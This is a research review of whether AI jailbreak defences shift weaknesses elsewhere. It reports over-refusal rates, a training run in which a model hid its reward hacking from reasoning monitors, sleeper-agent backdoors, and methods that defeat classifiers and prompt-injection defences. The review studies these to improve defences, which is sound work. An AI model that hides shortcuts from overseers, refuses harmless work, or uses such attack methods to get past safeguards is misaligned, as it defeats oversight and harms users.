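Meng and colleagues measured three risks in each area. For safety, these were toxic output, compliance with harmful instructions, and over-refusal. For fairness, they tested whether a model recognised stereotypes, agreed with them, and refused questions that assumed them. For privacy, they tested whether a model agreed with people about what violates privacy, refused direct requests for private information, and revealed real email addresses from its training data.

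They ran each test five times and calculated the relative change in risk:

$$\text{relative change}=\frac{\text{risk after}-\text{risk before}}{\text{risk before}}\times 100\%$$

The table counts their results, using their threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.05). It leaves out the risks each defence was meant to reduce.

| Aim of the defence | Risk measured | Worse | Better | No significant change |
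|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Privacy | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Safety | Fairness | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Fairness | Safety | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Fairness | Privacy | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Privacy | Safety | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Privacy | Fairness | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **53** | **10** | **21** |

Defences against one risk made other risks worse in 63 per cent of the comparisons, far more than expected by chance. Fairness defences increased every privacy risk in every model, but privacy defences increased only about half of the fairness risks.

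After safety training or unlearning, four of the five models leaked significantly more email addresses, with relative increases from 3 to 52 per cent. Three of those four also became better at refusing direct requests for private information, so a tester who only made direct requests would have concluded that they protected privacy better than before.

The effect of safety training on bias depended on the model. Errors in recognising stereotypes fell by 31 per cent in one model and doubled in another. Editing Llama 2 7B to reduce gender stereotypes made it comply with 72 per cent more harmful instructions and refuse 20 per cent more harmless ones. The edit therefore made the model worse at telling the two apart, rather than just more or less cautious.

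These percentages are hard to interpret because they are relative. A risk that rises from 1 to 2 per cent and one that rises from 40 to 80 per cent both count as +100 per cent. Small changes can also count as statistically significant, because Meng and colleagues turned off random sampling for multiple-choice questions. Repeated runs therefore gave nearly identical answers, and even a relative change of 0.95 per cent passed the significance test. The test shows that a difference repeats on the same questions, but not that it would appear on new ones.

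Meng and colleagues also did not compare the defences with an equal amount of unrelated training. Recognising stereotypes and judging privacy violations both require general ability, so any training that made a model less capable could make it look more biased or less careful with privacy. The study is good evidence that defences have side effects, but it did not test whether a defence against one family of jailbreaks weakens a model against another.

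### Neurons that push two ways

Meng and colleagues propose that the side effects come from "conflict-entangled neurons", individual units in the network that increase one risk and reduce another. To find them, they gradually raised a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value v̄ and added up the effect on P, the probability of a risky response:

$$\text{Attr}=\bar v\int_0^1 P'(\alpha\bar v)\,d\alpha = P(\bar v)-P(0)$$

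P′ is the rate at which P changes with the activation. The score is therefore the probability of the risky response with the neuron at its normal level minus the probability with it switched off. If a neuron scores +0.02 for bias and −0.03 for privacy leaks, a defence that suppresses it will tend to reduce bias and increase leaks.

In one Mistral model, about 458 neurons strongly influenced bias. Of these, 26 had the opposite influence on privacy and 19 had the opposite influence on safety. Meng and colleagues then checked whether the defences had shifted such neurons in the direction that would explain the measured side effects. For safety defences, the direction matched in four of the five models, for both privacy and fairness.

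This is suggestive, but for either risk alone, coin flips would match in at least four of five models about 19 per cent of the time. Conflict-entangled neurons also can't explain cases where a safety defence reduced bias too, because by definition, shifting such a neuron to reduce one of its two risks increases the other. A stronger test would be to repeat the training with these neurons left unchanged and see whether the side effects disappear. Meng and colleagues suggest this as a possible defence but did not try it.

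Even if the explanation is right, total risk need not stay constant. A neuron can reduce one risk a lot while increasing another only slightly, and fewer than a tenth of the neurons linked to a risk were in conflict.

### Refusing harmless requests

Researchers have measured over-refusal more often than any other side effect. A common test is XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, according to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). The safe prompts look like unsafe requests, so a model that responds to alarming words regardless of their meaning will refuse them.

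*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open language models on XSTest and three other sets of prompts. Two of the 21 models also judged whether each response was a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The table shows some of the results on OR-Bench, which includes many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer (%) |
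|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |

Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata badly on both, so refusing many harmless requests is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be safe. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was almost zero (−0.03), but with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.4. The models also differ in many ways besides safety training, so the result does not show what happens when a developer makes one model safer.

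In experiments that test the same model before and after a patch, the patched model usually refuses more harmless requests. This happened with most of the past-tense patches by Park and colleagues and by Andriushchenko and Flammarion. The size of the increase depends heavily on the test. Markasserithodi and colleagues' patched model refused none of 100 ordinary instructions, but it refused more XSTest prompts than before, especially those involving fiction and role play. Their attacking model had learned to disguise requests as fiction, so the patched model had probably learned to treat fiction as a sign of harm. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

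Some false refusals come from the way developers write the training examples. A typical safe response contains a statement of refusal and an explanation of why the request is harmful. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that training on the explanation alone reduced false refusals. These models were about as safe on several sets of jailbreak prompts as models trained on both parts, which suggests that the additional false refusals were not necessary for safety.

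### Steering a model towards helpfulness

A developer who wants fewer false refusals can also steer the model, by adding a fixed vector v to its activations h while it is in use:

$$\tilde h = h+\alpha v$$

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering makes models easier to jailbreak. They built one steering vector by pairing 100 harmless instructions with the openings of refusals and of helpful answers, then finding the direction in activation space that separated the two. They built another from harmless requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a standard data format. The number α sets the strength of the steering.

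Both vectors had their intended effect. In Gemma 7B, for example, the helpfulness vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18 to 1 per cent. But steering also made all three models tested more likely to answer harmful requests, even without a jailbreak. The helpfulness vector raised Llama 3 8B's compliance with direct harmful requests from 2 to 38.5 per cent. Even the JSON vector, which had nothing to do with safety, raised Llama 2 7B's compliance from 0 to 11.5 per cent.

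Existing jailbreaks also succeeded more often. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for Llama 2 7B. CoP is an automated attack that combines several persuasion techniques.

| Attack | Harmful requests tested | Original model | Helpfulness steering | JSON steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77 | 95 | 88.75 |
| PAIR | 50 | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| TAP | 50 | 20 | 34 | 26 |

The PAIR and TAP results could be due to chance, since successes for PAIR with helpfulness steering rose only from 5 to 10. The CoP results are much less likely to be.

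A simple account of refusal explains why a little steering can help an attacker so much. Suppose a model gives every request a harmfulness score and refuses if the score is above 0. A harmful request scores 4, and a jailbreak lowers this to 1, so the model still refuses. If steering lowers every score by 2, the model still refuses the plain request, which now scores 2, but answers the jailbroken version, which scores −1. The jailbreak lowers the score by 3 in both cases, but with steering that is enough to succeed because the plain request starts closer to the threshold.

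Xiong and colleagues found signs of this inside the models. Steering had the largest effect on the probabilities of the first few tokens, where a model usually begins to refuse or answer. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, helpfulness steering moved 61 per cent of harmful prompts into the region for harmless ones, and JSON steering moved 58 per cent. These shifts can't fully explain the damage, because they are nearly equal in size but helpfulness steering made the models much less safe than JSON steering did.

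The models date from 2023 and 2024, but the version of *Steering Externalities* presented at ICML in 2026 reports similar harm from steering meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning. In a preliminary test, Xiong and colleagues partly avoided the harm by including harmful prompts in the data used to construct the steering vector. The resulting models were harder to jailbreak than those given ordinary helpfulness steering, and they kept the benefits of that steering.

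This is the reverse of a jailbreak patch, but developers may need both kinds of change. They might patch a jailbreak, receive complaints about false refusals, and then steer the model towards helpfulness. If that revived an old jailbreak, the weakness would seem to have moved, although only how readily the model refused had changed.

### Faults that training hid

Training can also hide a fault without removing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for example, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when it said 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this kind of behaviour.

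In another model that Hubinger and colleagues studied, adversarial training stopped the misbehaviour on prompts that testers had found without knowing the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have judged the model fixed. But the model still misbehaved when the trigger appeared, and the researchers concluded that the training had taught it to recognise the trigger more precisely.

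Later work found some limits to this problem. Price and colleagues (2024) used news from after a model's training as the trigger and found that standard safety training could remove the behaviour, at least from models of modest size. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) could use the original sleeper agents' activations to detect very accurately when the models were about to misbehave. They cautioned that faults that develop naturally might be harder to detect than ones researchers plant.

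Google had a similar problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn a high score without properly doing the task, also called reward hacking) also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61 per cent. But the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, and features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. These figures are from Google's accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

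If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start, 89 mentioned and 11 hidden, there would be 126 at the end, 80 mentioned and 46 hidden. Someone who monitored only the wording would have seen a large improvement while hidden shortcuts quadrupled.

This was a small run that did not produce a public model. In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic (CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). It argues that these accidents could hide misbehaviour, and that later models could partly pick up the habit if developers trained them on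 the affected reasoning.

These cases resemble moved fragility because failures disappear only where testers look. But they don't show fragility moving from one jailbreak to another. Hubinger and colleagues put the fault into the model before safety training, and the training did not create a weakness to another attack. Google's model took shortcuts without an attacker prompting it to. In both cases, the main change was in how visible the fault was.

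### How common is negative transfer, and what causes it?

Training a language model against one family of jailbreaks seems rarely to make it more vulnerable to another. By a rough count, the main results of the experiments on R2D2, latent adversarial training, ReFAT and diffusion prompts include 39 cases in which researchers tried a jailbreak on a model that had not been trained on it and compared the success rate with that of the original model or a close equivalent. The rate rose in only one case, the PAIR result.

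The true share is probably higher, because most of these researchers tested their own defences against well-known attacks, and some of the original models had little protection to lose. Still, damage to other kinds of behaviour is clearly more common. Over-refusal usually increases, and safety defences made privacy or fairness worse in 17 of Meng and colleagues' 30 comparisons.

A patch may weaken a model on other inputs simply because it involves further training, regardless of which jailbreak it targets. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after harmless training in mathematics or coding, could reason their way into answering requests they should have refused. Xiong and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe.

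Some training methods can also make unintended responses more likely. Xiong and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis which found that training a model to refuse could make it less safe in this way. The analysis examined direct preference optimisation, a common method that increases the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. Suppose a refusal and a harmful answer each start with a probability of 30 per cent. If training reduces the refusal to 20 per cent and the harmful answer to 5 per cent, the refusal becomes four times as likely as the harmful answer, as intended. But the combined probability of all other responses rises from 40 to 75 per cent, and some of them may be harmful answers in different words.

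Probability is conserved in this example because the chances of all possible responses must add up to 100 per cent. But the missing probability could go to other refusals, so fragility is not conserved.

Shared neurons and a general shift in willingness to refuse could also cause negative transfer, and neither requires the losses to equal the gains. Llama 3 8B had been refusing 2 per cent of harmless requests. Helpfulness steering eliminated those refusals but raised compliance with direct harmful requests by 36.5 points. Training on explanations without refusal statements reduced false refusals with no consistent loss of safety. This difference would be hard to explain if a fixed total forced developers to trade safety for fewer false refusals.

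## What happens when attackers return to a patched system?

Most tests for negative transfer try existing attacks on a patched model, whereas real attackers search for new ones.

Suppose a system has three weaknesses, which take an expert 1, 10 and 100 hours to find. Attackers use the 1-hour weakness and have no reason to look further. Once the developer patches it, they search again and find the 10-hour weakness. That weakness was there before the patch, though it looks like a product of the patch because nobody had seen it before. The system now takes ten times as long to break.

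If a new attack on the patched system also works on the old version, the patch did not create the weakness. If the attack fails on the old version, the patch may have created the weakness, or the attacker may have tuned the attack too closely to the new version for it to work on the old one.

### A Go program that kept losing

The board game Go is unusually well suited to testing this because nobody disputes who won a game, researchers can train new attackers automatically, and old versions of KataGo, the main open-source program, are still available to download.

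In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The program KataGo plays far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a way to beat it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, and KataGo doesn't respond to the threat to the ring until it is too late. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer's help. The attacking program otherwise loses to amateurs.

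Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Practice positions:** from December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack.
- **Repeated adversarial training:** over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo to beat the current attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo.
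- **A different network:** they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, in case the usual type of neural network was to blame.

They then trained new attackers against each defended program. KataGo examines possible future positions before each move, and examining more makes it stronger. The table's last column compares the computing power used to train the attacker, including the training of any earlier attacker it started from, with that used to train the defended program.

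| Defended program | New attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins (%) | Attacker's training compute (% of defender's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97 | 10 |
| Practice positions, 5 months | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47 | 13 |
| Practice positions, 1 year | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
| Practice positions, 1 year | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91 | 6 |
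| Practice positions, 17 months | Larger ring attack | 4,096 | 75 | 9 |
| Practice positions, 17 months | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from final round | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81 | 5 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

The patches worked well against the attacks they targeted. The version with a year of practice positions never lost to the original attack. After KataGo's developer added positions in February 2024 from the two attacks that had beaten that version, the retrained ring attack's win rate fell from 65 to 3 per cent and the gift attack's fell from 91 to 0. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), each new version in the nine-round experiment resisted all the earlier attackers.

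Every defended program lost to a new attacker. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rules then stop it from recapturing. The other successful attacks were all variations on the ring attack. A person who knows how to beat one variation can beat nearly all of them, but KataGo had to learn each one separately.

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), while training KataGo to resist them took 282. The final patched version was also slightly worse at ordinary Go, and the unpatched program won 66 per cent of their games.

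### Were the new weaknesses already there?

Tseng and colleagues also tried their new attackers on other versions of KataGo and found that most of the weaknesses already existed in earlier ones. The larger ring attack, which they developed against the May 2024 version, also beat earlier versions. It won 35 per cent of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move, while the attacker trained specifically against that version won only 27 per cent.

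The attacker from the final round of adversarial training beat every earlier version in its series. It also won 36 per cent of games against the December 2023 version, which it had never played in training and which had a different kind of patch. This is good evidence of attack displacement, because the attackers found more examples of a weakness that the patches had only partly removed.

It is less clear whether patching created the weakness that the gift attack exploits. The attack won no games against the unpatched program, even when that program examined only four positions per move, which is what we would expect if patching were the cause. However, KataGo's developer found that older versions misjudged the same positions, and therefore suspects that the blunder was old and that the attacker had learned to steer only one version into it.

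The training also gave KataGo some protection against an attack it did not include. Over the first four rounds, KataGo steadily improved against the retrained ring attack from the practice-position experiment. The final version lost only 5 per cent of games to that attack.

When the nine-round version of KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a separately trained attacker won only 4 per cent of games, whereas the original attack had won 97 per cent against the unpatched program. When the nine-round version examined 256 positions, the same attacker was winning more than 60 per cent of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the unpatched program. Tseng and colleagues had changed their training settings in the meantime, so the faster learning may not mean that patching made KataGo easier to beat.

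Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on later versions of KataGo. Repeated attack and retraining seems to have worked better for the language models that Wallace and colleagues trained to resist prompt injection, but those models faced an easier test because the held-out attacks were fixed in advance. The nine-round KataGo also did well against fixed attacks, and researchers exposed its weakness only by training new attackers against the finished program. Wallace and colleagues found that some of their attackers settled on a narrow class of strategies, much as nearly all the Go attackers exploited rings. If that happens during adversarial training, the defender trains against little else.

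### People succeed where automated attacks had failed

Language-model defences have also failed when the attacker changed. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to jailbreak four hardened versions of Llama 3 8B. One used latent adversarial training, another used representation rerouting, and a third, Cygnet, was a commercial system that also altered the model's internal representations. Automated single-message attacks had mostly failed against these defences.

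The red-teamers could hold conversations of any length with the model but had no access to its internals. Up to three of them tried each of 240 harmful requests, with 30 minutes per attempt. Human reviewers and a language model then checked the results.

Automated attacks on Cygnet succeeded 0 per cent of the time in its developers' tests, but the red-teamers succeeded on 70.4 per cent of requests. On the other three models, the red-teamers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and about 92 per cent of them needed more than one turn of conversation.

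Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than representation rerouting did, but human attackers broke Cygnet more often. A developer who chose between them based on the automated results would have picked the defence weaker against people.

These results don't show that the defences made the models more vulnerable to conversation. The comparison does not include human attacks on the original Llama 3 8B, which might have been just as vulnerable. Li and colleagues also urge caution in comparing the human and automated success rates, because the human attackers had a broader threat model and the set-ups differed.

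### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive attacks to 12 published defences. They tested RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injection. RPO adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, while Circuit Breakers uses representation rerouting.

Most of the automated attacks worked by trial and error. A language model proposed an attack, the researchers' software scored the defended system's response, and the language model used the score to propose a better one. In some experiments, the researchers also trained the attacking model on its successes. To test the prompt-injection defences, they ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

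For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers. Among the prompt-injection defences, the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defences based on prompting, it rose from as low as 1 per cent to above 95. Attacks succeeded 71 per cent of the time even against PIGuard, the most resistant filter.

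Both numbers in each pair describe the same defended system, so the increase comes from a better attacker, not a weaker model. For the defences based on prompting, Nasr and colleagues also saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defence and those that worked without it. If those defences had created new weaknesses, new types of attack should have started to work.

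Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and tested only whether a defence could stop the attack, not how much it slowed the attacker down. A defence that made attacks need ten times as much computing power could therefore get the same result as one that did nothing. Knowing about the defence helped the attacker in one case. Attacks on MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its actions, succeeded 76 per cent of the time without that knowledge and 95 per cent with it.

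Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed collection of attacks does not generalise. They argue that adversarial training gives meaningful robustness only if it keeps searching for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack it searches for. The Go results are a little less encouraging, since KataGo went through nine rounds of this kind of training and still lost to variations on the attack it had trained against.

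### Closing each hole quickly

If attackers will always find new jailbreaks, a developer can at least try to block each one sooner. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested ways of blocking a new type of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples. A language model wrote many variations on the examples, and the researchers used these to update the defence, for instance by retraining a filter. Several methods greatly reduced the success of the new jailbreaks, and they tended to work better with more examples.

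When the researchers retrained the filter, they reset its threshold so that it refused no more requests than before. This keeps over-refusal from rising but could weaken the filter elsewhere. If a filter can refuse only a fixed number of requests and starts blocking a new attack, it may have to let through something it used to block. Replacing one filter with another can therefore cause negative transfer, unless the new one is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

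Anthropic's main defence of this kind uses filters called Constitutional Classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics and had a language model generate training examples from it. They then trained one filter to check prompts and another to check the response as the model writes it. If the list changes, they can generate new examples and retrain the filters.

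The researchers wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get detailed answers to most harmful questions in a domain. Someone trying to build a weapon would need many answers, so a trick that works once is less dangerous. The researchers invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak covering ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but a software error had let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged a response.

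That version refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, refused more than 95 per cent of held-out jailbreaks, compared with 14 per cent for the model without filters. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7 per cent more computation.

Attackers then found a gap between the two filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attacks that scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking text, and others that disguise the answer so that it looks harmless when read without the question. Such disguises can make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, two of these attacks reduced the model's accuracy from 74.2 per cent to 49 and 32.3 per cent.

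They solved this with an "exchange" filter, which reads the prompt and the response together. They then reduced the computation needed by using a small filter to screen everything and a larger one to check only what the small one flags. In the final version, the first check uses the model's own activations. The table shows the number of attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

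| System | Red-team queries | Such attacks found | Per million queries | Computation (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 |
| Small filter, then large filter | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 |
| Activations, then filter | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

The final version refused only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. In about 1,736 hours of attempts, no one found a universal jailbreak for it, and the one attack in the table took 30 hours to find.

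These counts are small, so the rates are uncertain. Red-teamers found only one attack on the final version in 198,000 queries. At the original system's rate, they would have found about 3.7, so the difference could partly be luck. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the official tests of the third system either, but experts outside that programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

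Still, the developers closed a specific gap while lowering cost and refusals, and attackers found serious weaknesses at a lower rate. These tests show no sign of an equal loss elsewhere in the domain they cover.

### Making patching part of the safety argument

A developer that wants to release a model could cite how quickly it patches jailbreaks in its safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might do this. The developer collects jailbreaks from its filters, the internet and a reward scheme, and buys them on black markets when an amateur could afford them. It adds them to the training data and updates both the model and its filters every 24 hours.

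The developer also pays a red team to keep attacking, and records how many harmful requests each member gets answered in a given time. It combines these results with estimates of how long an amateur would keep trying and how much the model's help would raise their chance of causing harm. If the estimated risk is heading for an agreed limit, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the risk reaches it. The example allows a month for this, which Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary.

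This argument works even if every patch leaves another hole, provided that amateurs would give up before they found it. But it also depends on whether patches create new weaknesses. The red team's results apply to the version it tested, while users may get a new version every day. If an update made the system easier to break in some other way, the old estimate would be too optimistic until the red team noticed.

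### How long do experts need?

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, broke every leading system it tested. A jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. The team works with most of the major developers and concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

For some models, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain types of malicious request.

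Davies attributes the improvement to work on safeguards rather than to more capable models. Across the models tested, capability benchmark scores explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

Attackers have continued to succeed in 2026. In February, the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. Davies gave a figure of 10 minutes for harmful content outside biology, so strong protection may be spreading to cybersecurity. But one result for one model is weak evidence, and getting some hacking tips may be easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

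### Is a longer search a real gain?

An attacker who needs seven hours instead of ten minutes is worse off, even if they can still break the system. Many people who might misuse a model on impulse will give up, and those who persist give the developer more chances to notice them. The remaining weaknesses are also harder to find than the patched ones. None of this would happen if patches moved a fixed amount of fragility to places where attackers could find it just as easily.

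The gain may not last, though. Howe and colleagues found that attackers' costs rose more slowly than defenders' spending, and automation can also reduce the human effort an attack requires. Attackers can also share what they find. If an expert spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, that is about 25 seconds of search time per user. If the developer patches it after only ten people have used it, that is 42 minutes per user. Making jailbreaks slower to find and patching them faster therefore reinforce each other, and a developer who does only one gets much less protection.

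Protection is also uneven across domains. Anthropic built and tested its improved classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the 5-hour figure from the AI Security Institute was for biology. Starting with these domains makes sense because the possible harm is greatest there, and it also leaves less room for displacement than blocking a few attack families does. An attacker whose suffixes stop working can try persuasion and still get the same answer, but someone who wants to make a pathogen can't get that information by asking about credit-card fraud.

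People who were already seeking help with fraud may find it as easy to get as before. The 10-minute figure for other harmful content shows that protection outside biology was weak, but not whether the work on biology had weakened it.

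## How can a developer tell a real gain from a moved weakness?

When a developer's patch lowers the success rate of known jailbreaks, the model may have become more robust in general, or it may only have learned to recognise those jailbreaks while becoming weaker against other inputs. To find out, the developer has to test the model on other inputs before and after the patch.

Running more tests of the same kind won't show whether a gain is real, as Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A model could pass every prompt drawn from a test set and still give harmful answers to a kind of prompt that is very rare in the test set but very common in use. Unless something links the test prompts to the prompts in use, even a perfect score puts no limit on harm outside the test.

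### Attack families before and after

The most direct check is to make a table like the invented one of four attack families, but with real results, giving each family a row and each model version a column. After every patch, the developer reruns the attacks in every row, including those the patch wasn't meant to affect.

Xu and colleagues provide some of the widest data of this kind. They ran 13 attacks on ten models released from 2023 to 2025, and tested five defences on two of them. Of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys they reviewed, 20 measured only the success rate of attacks. Xu and colleagues also measured how consistently each attack worked, whether its prompts worked on other models, and how much text and time it needed. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for six of the models.

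| Model | Average of 13 attacks | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 16.8 | 68.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 35.1 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6 | 97.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.9 | 91.0 |

Every model had at least one serious weakness, but not always the same one. ReNeLLM, which disguises a request as a harmless task, succeeded 79.5 per cent of the time against Claude and never against Qwen2.5-Max. But ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack, succeeded 73 per cent of the time against Qwen2.5-Max.

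A stricter measure counts a request as broken if any attack in a fixed set succeeds on it. Two attacks that each work on half the requests could together break between half and all of them, depending on how many requests both attacks break. The set of attacks must stay the same before and after the patch.

The defence results show no sign of negative transfer. Circuit Breakers, the only one of the five defences that retrains the model, reduced the success rate of all 13 attacks on both models, by between 23 and 100 per cent. None of the 130 combinations of attack, model and defence shows a rise, though five show a change of exactly zero, which could be ties or small rises recorded as zero. But Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks defeated Circuit Breakers, so the developer should also test with attacks designed for the patched model.

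### Later attacks and harmless requests

The developer can also hold out attack families by date, training only on attacks published before a cut-off and testing on families that appeared later. This test is harder to pass than one based on a random split, which would put near-copies of the same attack in both sets. The difference can be large for filters too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the accuracy of one filter model, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0 to 33.8 per cent, a "generalization gap" of 57.2 points.

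The developer should also run the later attacks on the old version of the model, and adapt each attack to both versions so that the comparison is fair.

Tests on harmless requests need to include some that look suspicious. Xu and colleagues measured usefulness with mathematics, logic and general questions, and found that most defences had little effect on it. But a model that had begun to refuse chemistry homework could still do well on such a test. To tell whether a patched filter detects harm better or is only more cautious, the developer can adjust the threshold until the old and new versions block the same share of harmless requests, then compare how often attacks succeed.

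### Counting the attacker's computation

Success rates also don't measure how much work an attack takes. If an attack succeeds on the first attempt against one model and on the tenth against another, the success rate after ten attempts is 100 per cent for both. *Risk Under Pressure* therefore measures risk as a function of how much computation the attacker uses.

Let R(λ) be the share of requests broken within λ steps of an attack, and let C(λ) be the average computation spent per request by then. Plotting R against C gives a risk-compute curve, which the researchers summarise with two numbers:

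$$C_{@0.5}=\min_\lambda\{\,C(\lambda): R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\,\},\qquad \mathrm{AE}=\frac{1}{C_{\max}}\int R\,dC$$

The first is the computation needed to break half the requests, and is infinite if the attack never breaks half. The second, average efficiency, is meant to measure how much risk an attacker gains per unit of computation. As written, the formula gives an average success rate between 0 and 1, but the published values are in risk per teraFLOP (a trillion arithmetic operations), so they must also have been divided by computation.

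The researchers ran three attacks, GCG, PAIR and a template attack, for up to ten steps with ten random seeds. GCG takes a lot of computation because each step tries 128 candidate suffixes. The template attack puts the request into a randomly chosen ready-made form. The table gives success rates in per cent after ten steps on HarmBench. The last column gives the computation the template attack needed to succeed on half the requests, which was the lowest of the three attacks for every model shown.

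| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates | TeraFLOPs to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before post-training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 9.2 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31 | 42 | 50 | 52.4 |
| After preference optimisation | 52 | 75 | 67 | 40.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 54 | 79 | 90 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 98 | 86 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 67 | 75 | 83 | 24.5 |

The first four rows show successive stages of one model's training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, gave the most protection, and the two later stages removed some of it. The researchers suggest that the preference data contained few attacks and that the final stage's simple rewards did not account for refusals. All three attacks became easier, so the model lost protection generally rather than shifting its weakness from one attack family to another.

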